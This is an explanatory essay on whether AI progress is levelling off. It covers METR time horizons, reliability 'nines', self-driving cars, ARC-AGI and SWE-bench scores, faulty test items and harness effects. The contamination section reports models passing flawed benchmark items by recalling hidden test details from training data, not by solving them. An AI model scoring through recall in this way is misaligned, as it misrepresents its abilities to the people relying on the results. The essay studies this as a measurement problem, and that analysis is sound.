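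Methods improved over the same period, so this doesn't show what a halving would take through compute alone. Among models of similar age, the larger ones did better mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long ones. So size by itself seems to help least with long tasks. The sample also favours AI, because it covers only work that involves text, and only tasks on which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model would save at least a tenth of the time. Tasks far out in the tail may be missing from it.

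### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

The most common measure of difficulty that doesn't come from AI results is how long a task takes humans, which METR uses for its time horizons. METR's standard method assumes that, for a given AI system, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount.

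Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data, which cover 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from how long it takes humans and which systems solved it. They also estimated the shape of the curve relating human time to difficulty from the data. Their model allows for groups of related tasks that are unusually hard or easy.

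The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one, but a 5-hour task is a good deal more difficult than a 30-minute one, even though human time rises tenfold in both cases. This means a system's ability grows much less when its time horizon moves from 3 to 30 minutes than when it moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

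The new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into time. After rescaling, these almost coincide with METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length.

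*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found more support for the straight line. It estimated difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks and compared it with human time on 170 METR tasks. A straight line accounted for 81 percent of the variation, with human time rising about 2.26-fold for each unit of difficulty. The two results are compatible because a line can fit well over a range from seconds to many hours and still be wrong for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

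METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern must continue beyond that. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere past 30 hours, horizons will seem to stall there even if ability keeps growing at the same rate, and they will rise quickly if the difficulty curve flattens again.

### Using the distribution to detect a slowdown

If the difficulty distribution were known in advance, a benchmark score could show whether ability was growing more slowly. One suggestion is to use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose task lengths appear to be *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If time horizons grow by a constant factor each year, their logarithm rises in a straight line. The score should then follow the S-shaped curve of the normal model, so the first half of its rise can be used to predict the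 second half.

Suppose a benchmark's top score goes from 20 to 50 percent in ten months. If ability keeps growing steadily, the score should reach 80 percent ten months later and 99 percent about 18 months after that. If going from 80 to 99 percent takes three years instead, growth has slowed, and the upper half of the curve on a chart would be more drawn out than the lower half.

The idea is sound in principle, but the signal would be weak in any one benchmark, so detecting it would require combining several. The evidence that the lengths are lognormal is also thin. Annotators sorted the SWE-bench Verified problems into only four classes, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, and many curves would fit four numbers. If the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also applies to these problems, a steadily improving system would solve a large group of them at almost the same time and then seem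 to slow down. Faulty test items could also make progress seem to slow, because they hold scores down near the top.

### Hard for people and hard for AI

All of this assumes that cases hard for people are also hard for AI. Human and AI difficulty are related, but how closely depends on the kind of task.

The relation is strongest for software tasks like METR's and looser in mathematics. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a set of 500 problems, those that humans rated harder were typically harder for AI too, but their estimated difficulty for AI also varied more. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human ratings of mathematics problems and the accuracy of language models, where −1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. On most of the question sets in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*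 (2025), the correlation between human and AI difficulty was close to zero.

Part of the contrast probably comes from how much the tasks vary in the time they take humans. METR's run from a few seconds to more than a day, and over such a wide range almost any measure of difficulty will correlate somewhat with human time. Exam questions vary much less in how long they take. But range can't be the whole explanation, because the occupational tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study also ran from minutes to days, and a tenfold increase in human time lowered AI's success rate by only about 7 percentage points.

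Some of the mismatches between what people and models find hard are large. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on simple chores that economists use in experiments to make people exert effort. The models got every addition right but were weak at counting zeros, which people find less demanding. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 76 percent of the tasks that take people over two hours were also hard for agents. Among the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for agents and 44 percent were hard. (These last two figures are about one-ninth and four-ninths, so the group may be very small.) One task is to close a pop-up window that moves around the screen. People do this without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

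The last 200 sentences in the translation example might therefore include some that a child could translate. The 200 are the hardest for existing programs, and other sentences could be hard for a program that works differently.

The difficulty of the remaining cases is also hard to estimate. Item response theory ranks cases by comparing the systems that solved them with those that didn't, so it can't rank cases that every system fails. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of one cybersecurity benchmark because the estimates would have been unreliable. The unsolved fifth of a benchmark may be slightly too hard for the best system or far too hard, and the scores up to 80 percent would be the same either way.

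## Reliability and the case of self-driving cars

Suppose a translation program gets 99 percent of sentences right, and a client sends it contracts of 100 sentences each. One wrong sentence can make a contract worthless. If errors occur at random, the chance that a contract has none is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. Nearly two in three contracts contain a mistake, and the client has to check all of them to find out which.

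If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets 80 percent of steps right finishes a ten-step task about one time in nine. The table also shows that progress looks different depending on whether people count single steps or whole tasks. When the success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, it gains 9 points and then less than 1, so progress seems to be levelling off. Over the same period, the success rate on 100-step tasks rises from almost nothing to 37 percent and then to 90 percent.

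The formula is usually too pessimistic, because it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Suppose 100 contracts contain 100 wrong sentences in total, all in five very technical contracts. The program still gets 99 percent of sentences right, but 95 contracts are perfect. Even if errors are independent, a reviewer who finds and fixes nine out of ten cuts the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which raises the share of perfect contracts from 37 percent to 90 percent with no change to the program.

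### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each *nine* is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90 percent success is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that driverless cars had taken so long because the work was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first nine, he said, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought his team had got through two or three nines in about five years.

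People often retell this as a claim that each nine is harder than the last, but he didn't say that. The mistake is easy to make because the work per case does rise. Out of 1,000 cases, reaching the first nine means solving 900, the second another 90, and the third another 9. If each nine takes the same work, each newly solved case takes ten times as much work as a case in the previous nine. The plateau argument's premise that effort per case rises is then true, but the failure rate still falls tenfold with each equal amount of work.

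After n nines the failure rate is 10^−n, so its logarithm falls by the same amount with each unit of work. Each nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. If a nine takes two years, a system that starts at 90 percent reaches 99 percent after two years, 99.9 after four and 99.99 after six. The last four years look like a plateau on a percentage chart, but all six lie on a straight line when the failure rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

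A count of nines means little without a unit, such as miles driven. In the interview, Patel said humans make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years, which is 5.6 nines per mile. A car that makes a mistake every ten miles has one nine per mile and needs another 4.6 to match a person. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, this would take between 8 and 12 years. A wait of about a decade is therefore consistent with steady progress and isn't by itself a sign that progress stalled.

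There is little evidence for his rule. It comes from one engineer's experience, and he was unsure of the count. Tesla's fleet and its supply of driving data grew a great deal in those years, so even if each nine took the same time, that wouldn't show that each took the same work. In the study of occupational tasks by Mertens and colleagues, failure rates fell at a pace that would add one nine every seven to nine years, while developers were multiplying their compute.

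The popular retelling is right about testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in N trials, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much testing as the last. Companies with paying customers have an advantage because every ordinary trip also serves as a trial.

### The half-life model

Software agents have a similar problem with long tasks, and METR's data make it possible to measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the arithmetic of steps to these data. Nobody has counted the steps in METR's tasks, so he measured each task's length by the minutes a person would need. His model assumes a constant *hazard rate*, which means an agent that hasn't failed yet has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human work, however far it has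 got.

The chance of success then declines exponentially with the length of the task. Each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is its 50 percent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts that the horizon at any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50 percent horizon. The horizon for 80 percent success is therefore about a third (0.322) of the 50 percent horizon, for 90 percent about a seventh, and for 99 percent about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent, and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

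Karpathy's rule follows from this model if horizons grow exponentially. In METR's early data, they doubled every seven months. A tenfold cut in the failure rate on a task of fixed length takes a little over three doublings, so each nine would take about two years. The match with Tesla's pace is a coincidence. If horizons doubled every four months, a nine would take about 13 months.

### Why 80 percent horizons are so short

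The measured gap between the two horizons is larger than a factor of three. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. The table compares METR's estimates for four models with what a constant hazard rate would imply. The first three estimates come from its original task set and the last from a larger set introduced in January 2026.

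| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon measured | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 4-fold |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 5.5-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 11-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 14-fold |

Noise accounts for part of this gap. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, and many of the longer ones were about cybersecurity, where the model did badly. Poor results on mid-length tasks flatten the curve that METR fits, which puts the two horizons further apart.

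The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are no more certain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The following month, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave Opus 4.6's horizon as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. But noise should make some gaps too narrow and others too wide, whereas all four models in the table miss the prediction in the same direction.

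Ord now thinks his constant hazard rate was wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. The formula gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

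With k at 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's ratio is close to this, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's horizons is much wider. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human value, which would have explained its unusual gap. But its estimated k was similar to the other models', and he wrote that he was "pretty puzzled".

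The pattern may have little to do with what happens within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's success curves are not enough to distinguish a falling hazard from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on every task, but half the tasks suit it and have a half-life of 20 hours, while the other half don't and have a half-life of 30 minutes. Its overall 50 percent horizon is just under 2 hours, and its 80 percent horizon is about 21 minutes. That is a 5.5-fold gap, even though the hazard never changes within a task. The short tasks the agent fails are mostly unsuitable ones, and the long tasks it completes are nearly all suitable ones.

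METR's repeated runs show that tasks differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60 percent.

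Zhao uses these repeated runs to test whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. Even if tasks differ, a constant hazard implies that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task does. If the hazard falls, double successes on the one-hour task should be rarer than single successes on the two-hour task. In METR's data they are not clearly rarer for any model. For the five leading models in the older release they are more common, which counts against a falling hazard and may even suggest a rising one. Zhao cautions that this result depends on assumptions the data can't verify, and that in the newer release it changes with how METR obtained the human times. Differences between tasks still look like the better explanation for most of the gap.

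If an agent with an 80 percent success rate fails at random, running it again will often produce a correct answer, which helps if someone can recognise it. If it always fails the same fifth of tasks, running it again doesn't help, but users can learn which tasks not to give it.

At higher success rates, the estimated horizons depend mostly on the choice of formula. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of five hours would have a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes under a constant hazard, and about 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives 99 percent horizons a twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and that it's unclear from the data which curve is right. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. To estimate them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

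Reliability can keep improving even when the gap is wide. In METR's original paper, 80 percent horizons doubled every 204 days and 50 percent horizons every 207. GPT-5 raised the best 80 percent horizon from 20 minutes to 25, as tdo (2025) noted on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. Progress seemed to stall in late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 32 minutes in November and Claude Opus 4.5 then reached only 27. Claude Opus 4.6 passed an hour in February 2026, though the comparison is loose because the task set had changed.

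Agents do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tidy tasks, but their success rates on ordinary work are rising too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. With a constant hazard, doubling the task length should have cut October's 46 percent to about 21 percent, but the actual rate was higher, as in METR's data. The kind of work again mattered a great deal. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

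In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He adds that at 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts projected. He seems right about the length of tasks AI can do, since the success rate on even the shorter group of tasks was far below 80 percent in October. But the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so it had not plateaued.

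### Self-driving cars from 1986 to 2026

Self-driving cars are the longest public test of what happens after a system handles most cases. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to 1986, when a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Around 2014 a friend at what is now Waymo, Google's sister company, gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car. The car made no mistakes, and he thought the technology was very close. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

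Progress was much slower after that. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring the car from the front passenger seat, and added a few cars without a monitor on board in January 2026.

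Demonstrations misled people because a visitor will almost certainly get a perfect drive whether the car fails on one trip in 100 or one in 10,000. Someone who took a ride every year from 2014 would have noticed little change, even if the failure rate had fallen a hundredfold. Karpathy says he is now "very unimpressed by demos".

By the autumn of 2026 Waymo was running a large commercial service. At the start of September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Herger's title is a question because outsiders have to estimate the size of Waymo's fleet, which the company doesn't publish.

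The figures for California are more reliable because companies must report to the state's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. In the spring of 2025, Waymo was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, up from about 50,000 a year earlier.

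Safety is harder to measure. Waymo's researchers compared its record over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, an improvement of a little less than one nine. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison.

That distance is too short to show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the same distance. To show at the usual level of confidence that its driverless cars do better, a company would need roughly 230 million miles without a death.

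### Has driving reached a plateau?

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He said Waymo had very few cars because each one cost more than it earned. He also called the empty driver's seat a little deceptive, since people in remote centres helped the cars. In his view, the companies had partly moved the driver to a place where passengers couldn't see him. He will consider the job finished when people no longer need a driving licence.

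Some of this has dated quickly, and he offered some of it only as a guess, telling Patel that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo says its remote staff answer questions from cars that are unsure what to do, but don't steer them. The cost depends on how often the cars ask. If each car needs one minute of help per hour, one person can serve at most 60 cars, and even a busy helpline replaces nearly all the drivers. If the cars need help half the time, one person can serve at most two, and the helpline replaces no more than half the drivers. Waymo's growth makes the second case hard to believe, but outsiders can't check the ratio of staff to cars from ride counts.

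His point about money has held up better. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Those miles are equally good evidence that the cars can drive, but they bring in no fares.

Waymo also still provides only a tiny share of all driving. If California's 39 million people each make two or three trips a day, Waymo carries roughly one in 2,000 of the state's trips. Sceptics and their critics disagree partly because they measure against different totals. Waymo handles nearly every trip it accepts within the areas it serves, but its share of all driving worldwide is far below 1 percent. Neither figure is stuck, since the first is already near 100 percent and the second has been growing for years as the company adds cars and cities.

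The driving record doesn't support the claim that progress stops. It fits a slowdown only on a percentage scale, where each additional nine of reliability adds a tenth as many points as the one before. It best supports the third meaning of "plateau", in which a system stays useless until researchers have solved the last part of the problem. For years, cars that could manage almost every trip on a good day were almost useless as driverless taxis, because nobody could predict which trip would go wrong and a failure could kill someone.

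Even that holds only for cars with no human in charge. Drivers paid for partial automation throughout those years because they sat at the wheel and could take over. Waymo's remote staff provide a more limited form of the same backup. A car that stops and requests help makes its failure visible, as Bar-Hillel wanted translation programs to do, and it can be useful with fewer nines of reliability than a car that keeps driving despite the failure.

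Patel doubted that other uses of AI would take as long as self-driving. He suggested that much of the time in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from general models without extra work. He also argued that copying software is far cheaper than building cars. Karpathy wasn't sure about the first point but accepted the second. He thought production software resembled driving more than people assume, because one bad error can expose the personal data of millions.

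On his account, the delay depends on how much harm a failure does and whether someone is there to catch it. A rough translation that an editor will read anyway can be useful even if it is less than 90 percent reliable, while a driverless car must complete more than 99.999 percent of miles without a failure just to match a human driver.

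## How benchmark scores have moved from 20 percent to the top

Self-driving cars took decades to get from the first demonstrations to a large commercial service. Benchmark scores have risen much faster. Because a benchmark's items stay fixed and its results are dated, we can compare how long AI took to climb from 20 to 80 percent with how long it then took to get near the top.

Three of the best-documented tests come from ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzles that most people can solve but AI systems at first cannot. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, according to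 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier of that mathematics benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard programming test, until OpenAI dropped it in favour of SWE-bench Pro and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Scores on other tests are still far from 100 percent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* puts the best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, at 53.9 percent in November 2026.

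| Test and version | Best scores and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (September 2024), 87.5% (December 2024), 98% (February 2026) | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025), 84.6% (February 2026), 92.5% (July 2026), 95.0% (September 2026) | ARC Prize; OpenAI for the last |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.5% (March 2026), 30.2% (July 2026), 62.7% (September 2026) | ARC Prize |
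| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's memory features added | 99.9% (September 2026) | ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025, original 50 problems), 98% (September 2026, 43 problems after corrections) | Epoch AI; OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (August 2025), 80.9% (by February 2026), over 90% (April 2026) | OpenAI; Anthropic for the last |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3%, then 80.3% eight months later | OpenAI |
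| AutomationBench | 53.9% (November 2026) | Hindustan Times |

### How long the last stretch should take

We can only call the final gains slow by comparing them with a steady pace. If a score gains the same number of points every month, going from 80 to 95 percent takes a quarter as long as going from 20 to 80. If each month removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, the two take equally long, because each cuts the error rate to a quarter of what it was, first from 80 percent to 20 and then from 20 to 5.

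A third measure is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share solved to the share unsolved. Log-odds are -2.94 at 5 percent, -1.39 at 20, 0 at 50, 1.39 at 80 and 2.94 at 95. Rising from 20 to 80 percent adds 2.77, and rising from 80 to 95 adds 1.56. If log-odds increase at a steady pace, the second rise takes 56 percent as long as the first.

The log-odds scale is symmetric around 50 percent, so a rise from 5 to 20 percent is as large as a rise from 80 to 95. In the simplest version of item response theory, log-odds increase linearly with ability if all the items are equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard items, so log-odds are only a useful convention.

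Progress on ARC-AGI-1 slowed on all three measures. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 20 percent in September 2024, and a preview of its successor o3 scored 87.5 percent three months later. Scores took about 14 more months to pass 95 percent. But the o3 preview used thousands of dollars of computation per puzzle, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored far lower. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 98 percent in February 2026, cost 52 cents per puzzle. Between the two records, the score rose by about ten points and the cost per puzzle fell more than a thousandfold, but a chart of top scores doesn't show the fall in cost.

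The other tests are harder to time because the dated scores are far apart. On FrontierMath Tier 4, scores rose from about 5 to 98 percent in 14 months, so any slowdown near the top lasted less than that. On SWE-bench Pro, scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. On ARC-AGI-3, scores with the standard software rose from almost zero to 62.7 percent in under six months.

### ARC-AGI-2 worked through

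ARC-AGI-2 has the best record of progress at high scores. Its best score rose from below 20 percent in May 2025 to above 80 percent nine months later, and the next 10.4 points took another seven months.

| Period | Share solved | Points gained | Cut in the remainder | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to February 2026 (9 months) | 3.0% to 84.6% | 81.6 | 84% | 5.18 |
| February to July 2026 (5 months) | 84.6% to 92.5% | 7.9 | 51% | 0.81 |
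| July to September 2026 (2 months) | 92.5% to 95.0% | 2.5 | 33% | 0.43 |
| February to September 2026 (7 months) | 84.6% to 95.0% | 10.4 | 68% | 1.24 |

After the score reached 84.6 percent, progress slowed to a sixth of its earlier pace in percentage points (from about 9 a month to 1.5) and to a little under a third in log-odds (from 0.58 a month to 0.18). But the share of puzzles left unsolved shrank almost as fast as before, halving about every 4.3 months instead of every 3.4. In the seven months that look like a stall on a percentage chart, AI solved two-thirds of the puzzles that no earlier system had solved.

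These figures are rough. ARC Prize scores models on 120 puzzles, so the gain from July to September comes to three puzzles, a difference chance could easily produce. The September score also comes from OpenAI itself. When scores are low, a single puzzle changes the log-odds a lot, and one more or fewer in May 2025 would change the first rise by about 0.3. The fall in the remainder between February and September is much more reliable because it rests on about 12 puzzles.

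Early scores on the same test served as evidence that AI was progressing slowly. In April 2025, a few weeks after ARC-AGI-2 came out, a forum user listed scores of 0.0 percent for seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, and remarked that a chart of them would be mostly a flat line. The user gave this as one of several reasons to expect that by 2030 there would be no artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human's general ability to learn and reason. Another user replied that models might not yet have learned to solve such puzzles and could jump to very high scores within a generation or two. Ten months later the best score was 84.6 percent.

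The scores did stay flat, but they were a poor measure of the models' progress. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, yet both got the same score on a test that was too hard for them. A test can't show differences in ability if all the systems score zero or all score 100 percent.

The post described ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar, meant to give AI some hope of a high score within a few years, and said that even a perfect score would not demonstrate AGI. The larger forecast therefore remains open. But the post also said that several years without a high score would show slow progress, and by that standard progress was fast.

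### Faulty items set a ceiling

Some plateaus come from flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong for some items, a system that answers everything correctly will still lose marks. The highest score such a system can get is the test's *measurement ceiling*.

Suppose the answer key for the 1,000 translated sentences is wrong for 100 of them, so a perfect program scores 90 percent. One program translates 80 percent of the other 900 sentences correctly and scores 72 percent. A later one translates 99 percent of them correctly and scores 89 percent. The error rate on those 900 sentences has fallen from 20 percent to 1 percent, but the published error rate has fallen only from 28 percent to 11 percent. Later progress will look like a plateau because the published error rate can't fall below 10 percent.

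SWE-bench Verified seems to have had this problem. Each of its 500 items comes from a real bug that programmers fixed in a public software project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes only if the resulting code passes tests that the model cannot see. The best score rose by only six points between August 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or the benchmark.

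The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In about 49, the hidden tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used another name failed. In about 26, the tests were too broad. One description asked for a single repair in a mathematics library, but the tests also checked two other repairs that the original programmers had made at the same time. OpenAI had created the Verified set in 2024 to remove such problems, and three experts had reviewed every candidate, so these flaws are evidently hard to catch.

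On the most flattering reading, all 82 problems were impossible, so the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and a model that scored 80.9 percent would have solved nearly 97 percent of the sound problems. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its staff considered almost impossible. If a model with a score of 80.9 percent had done the same, and those 31 were among the 82, it would have solved about 89 percent of the sound problems. On these assumptions, the share of sound problems left unsolved could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 percent, compared with the 19 percent that the score suggests. The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so its 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole test.

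Models could also exceed the ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of more than 90 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which required passing at least 32 of the 82 flawed items. The model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or recalled the solutions from its training data.

FrontierMath also needed correcting, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version that addressed errors in 42 percent of all problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The early score of about 5 percent and the later one of 98 percent therefore come from different sets of problems. The difference is much too large for the correction to explain, but small differences between scores on the two versions mean very little. When every model gets a problem wrong, the problem may be very hard or the answer key may be wrong, so a stall near the top of a difficult test doesn't support any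 forecast until someone has checked the answers.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they sampled. The problems included wrong labels, ambiguous questions, unstable test software and questions that had leaked into training data.

### Contamination

A model may have seen a test's questions or answers during training. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it raises the model's score without a matching rise in ability. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its problems and solutions come from public code that developers use to train models.

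To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach as it went. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Given only the ID of one problem, Gemini reproduced its description and the fix.

Contamination helps a model most on faulty items. In one problem, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled this setting from a later release of the software and guessed that the tests would check for it. A model relying only on programming skill would have failed. Faulty items had lowered the score, and recall recovered some of the lost points, so a gain of a few points near the ceiling could reflect better programming or just better recall.

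Someone who expects a plateau can dismiss gains above 80 percent as memorised answers, and some evidence supports this explanation for this test. The explanation is weaker for tests with private questions. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles behind its official scores off the public internet, though companies do see them when their models take the test.

### The same model, 17.5 or 99.9 percent

A model takes an interactive test through a *harness*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the harness as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. Changing the harness can move a score by as much as a new generation of models can.

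ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds features from the model's developer, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives some of the results, which ARC Prize published for each reasoning effort setting.

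| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of the run | Provider Adapter harness | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The record was 30.2 percent in July. A new model raised it by 32.5 points on the Standard harness, and switching to the Provider Adapter harness added another 37 points. The Standard scores could be read as evidence of a plateau, and the Provider Adapter scores as evidence that the problem is solved.

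OpenAI had found the effect earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model's score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

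The higher figure may be legitimate. A person playing such a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning removes a feature that ordinary users may have. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to cope with the Standard harness anyway, and that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It now publishes both results and labels the condition for each. Either series can show whether progress has slowed, as long as all the scores compared come from that series.

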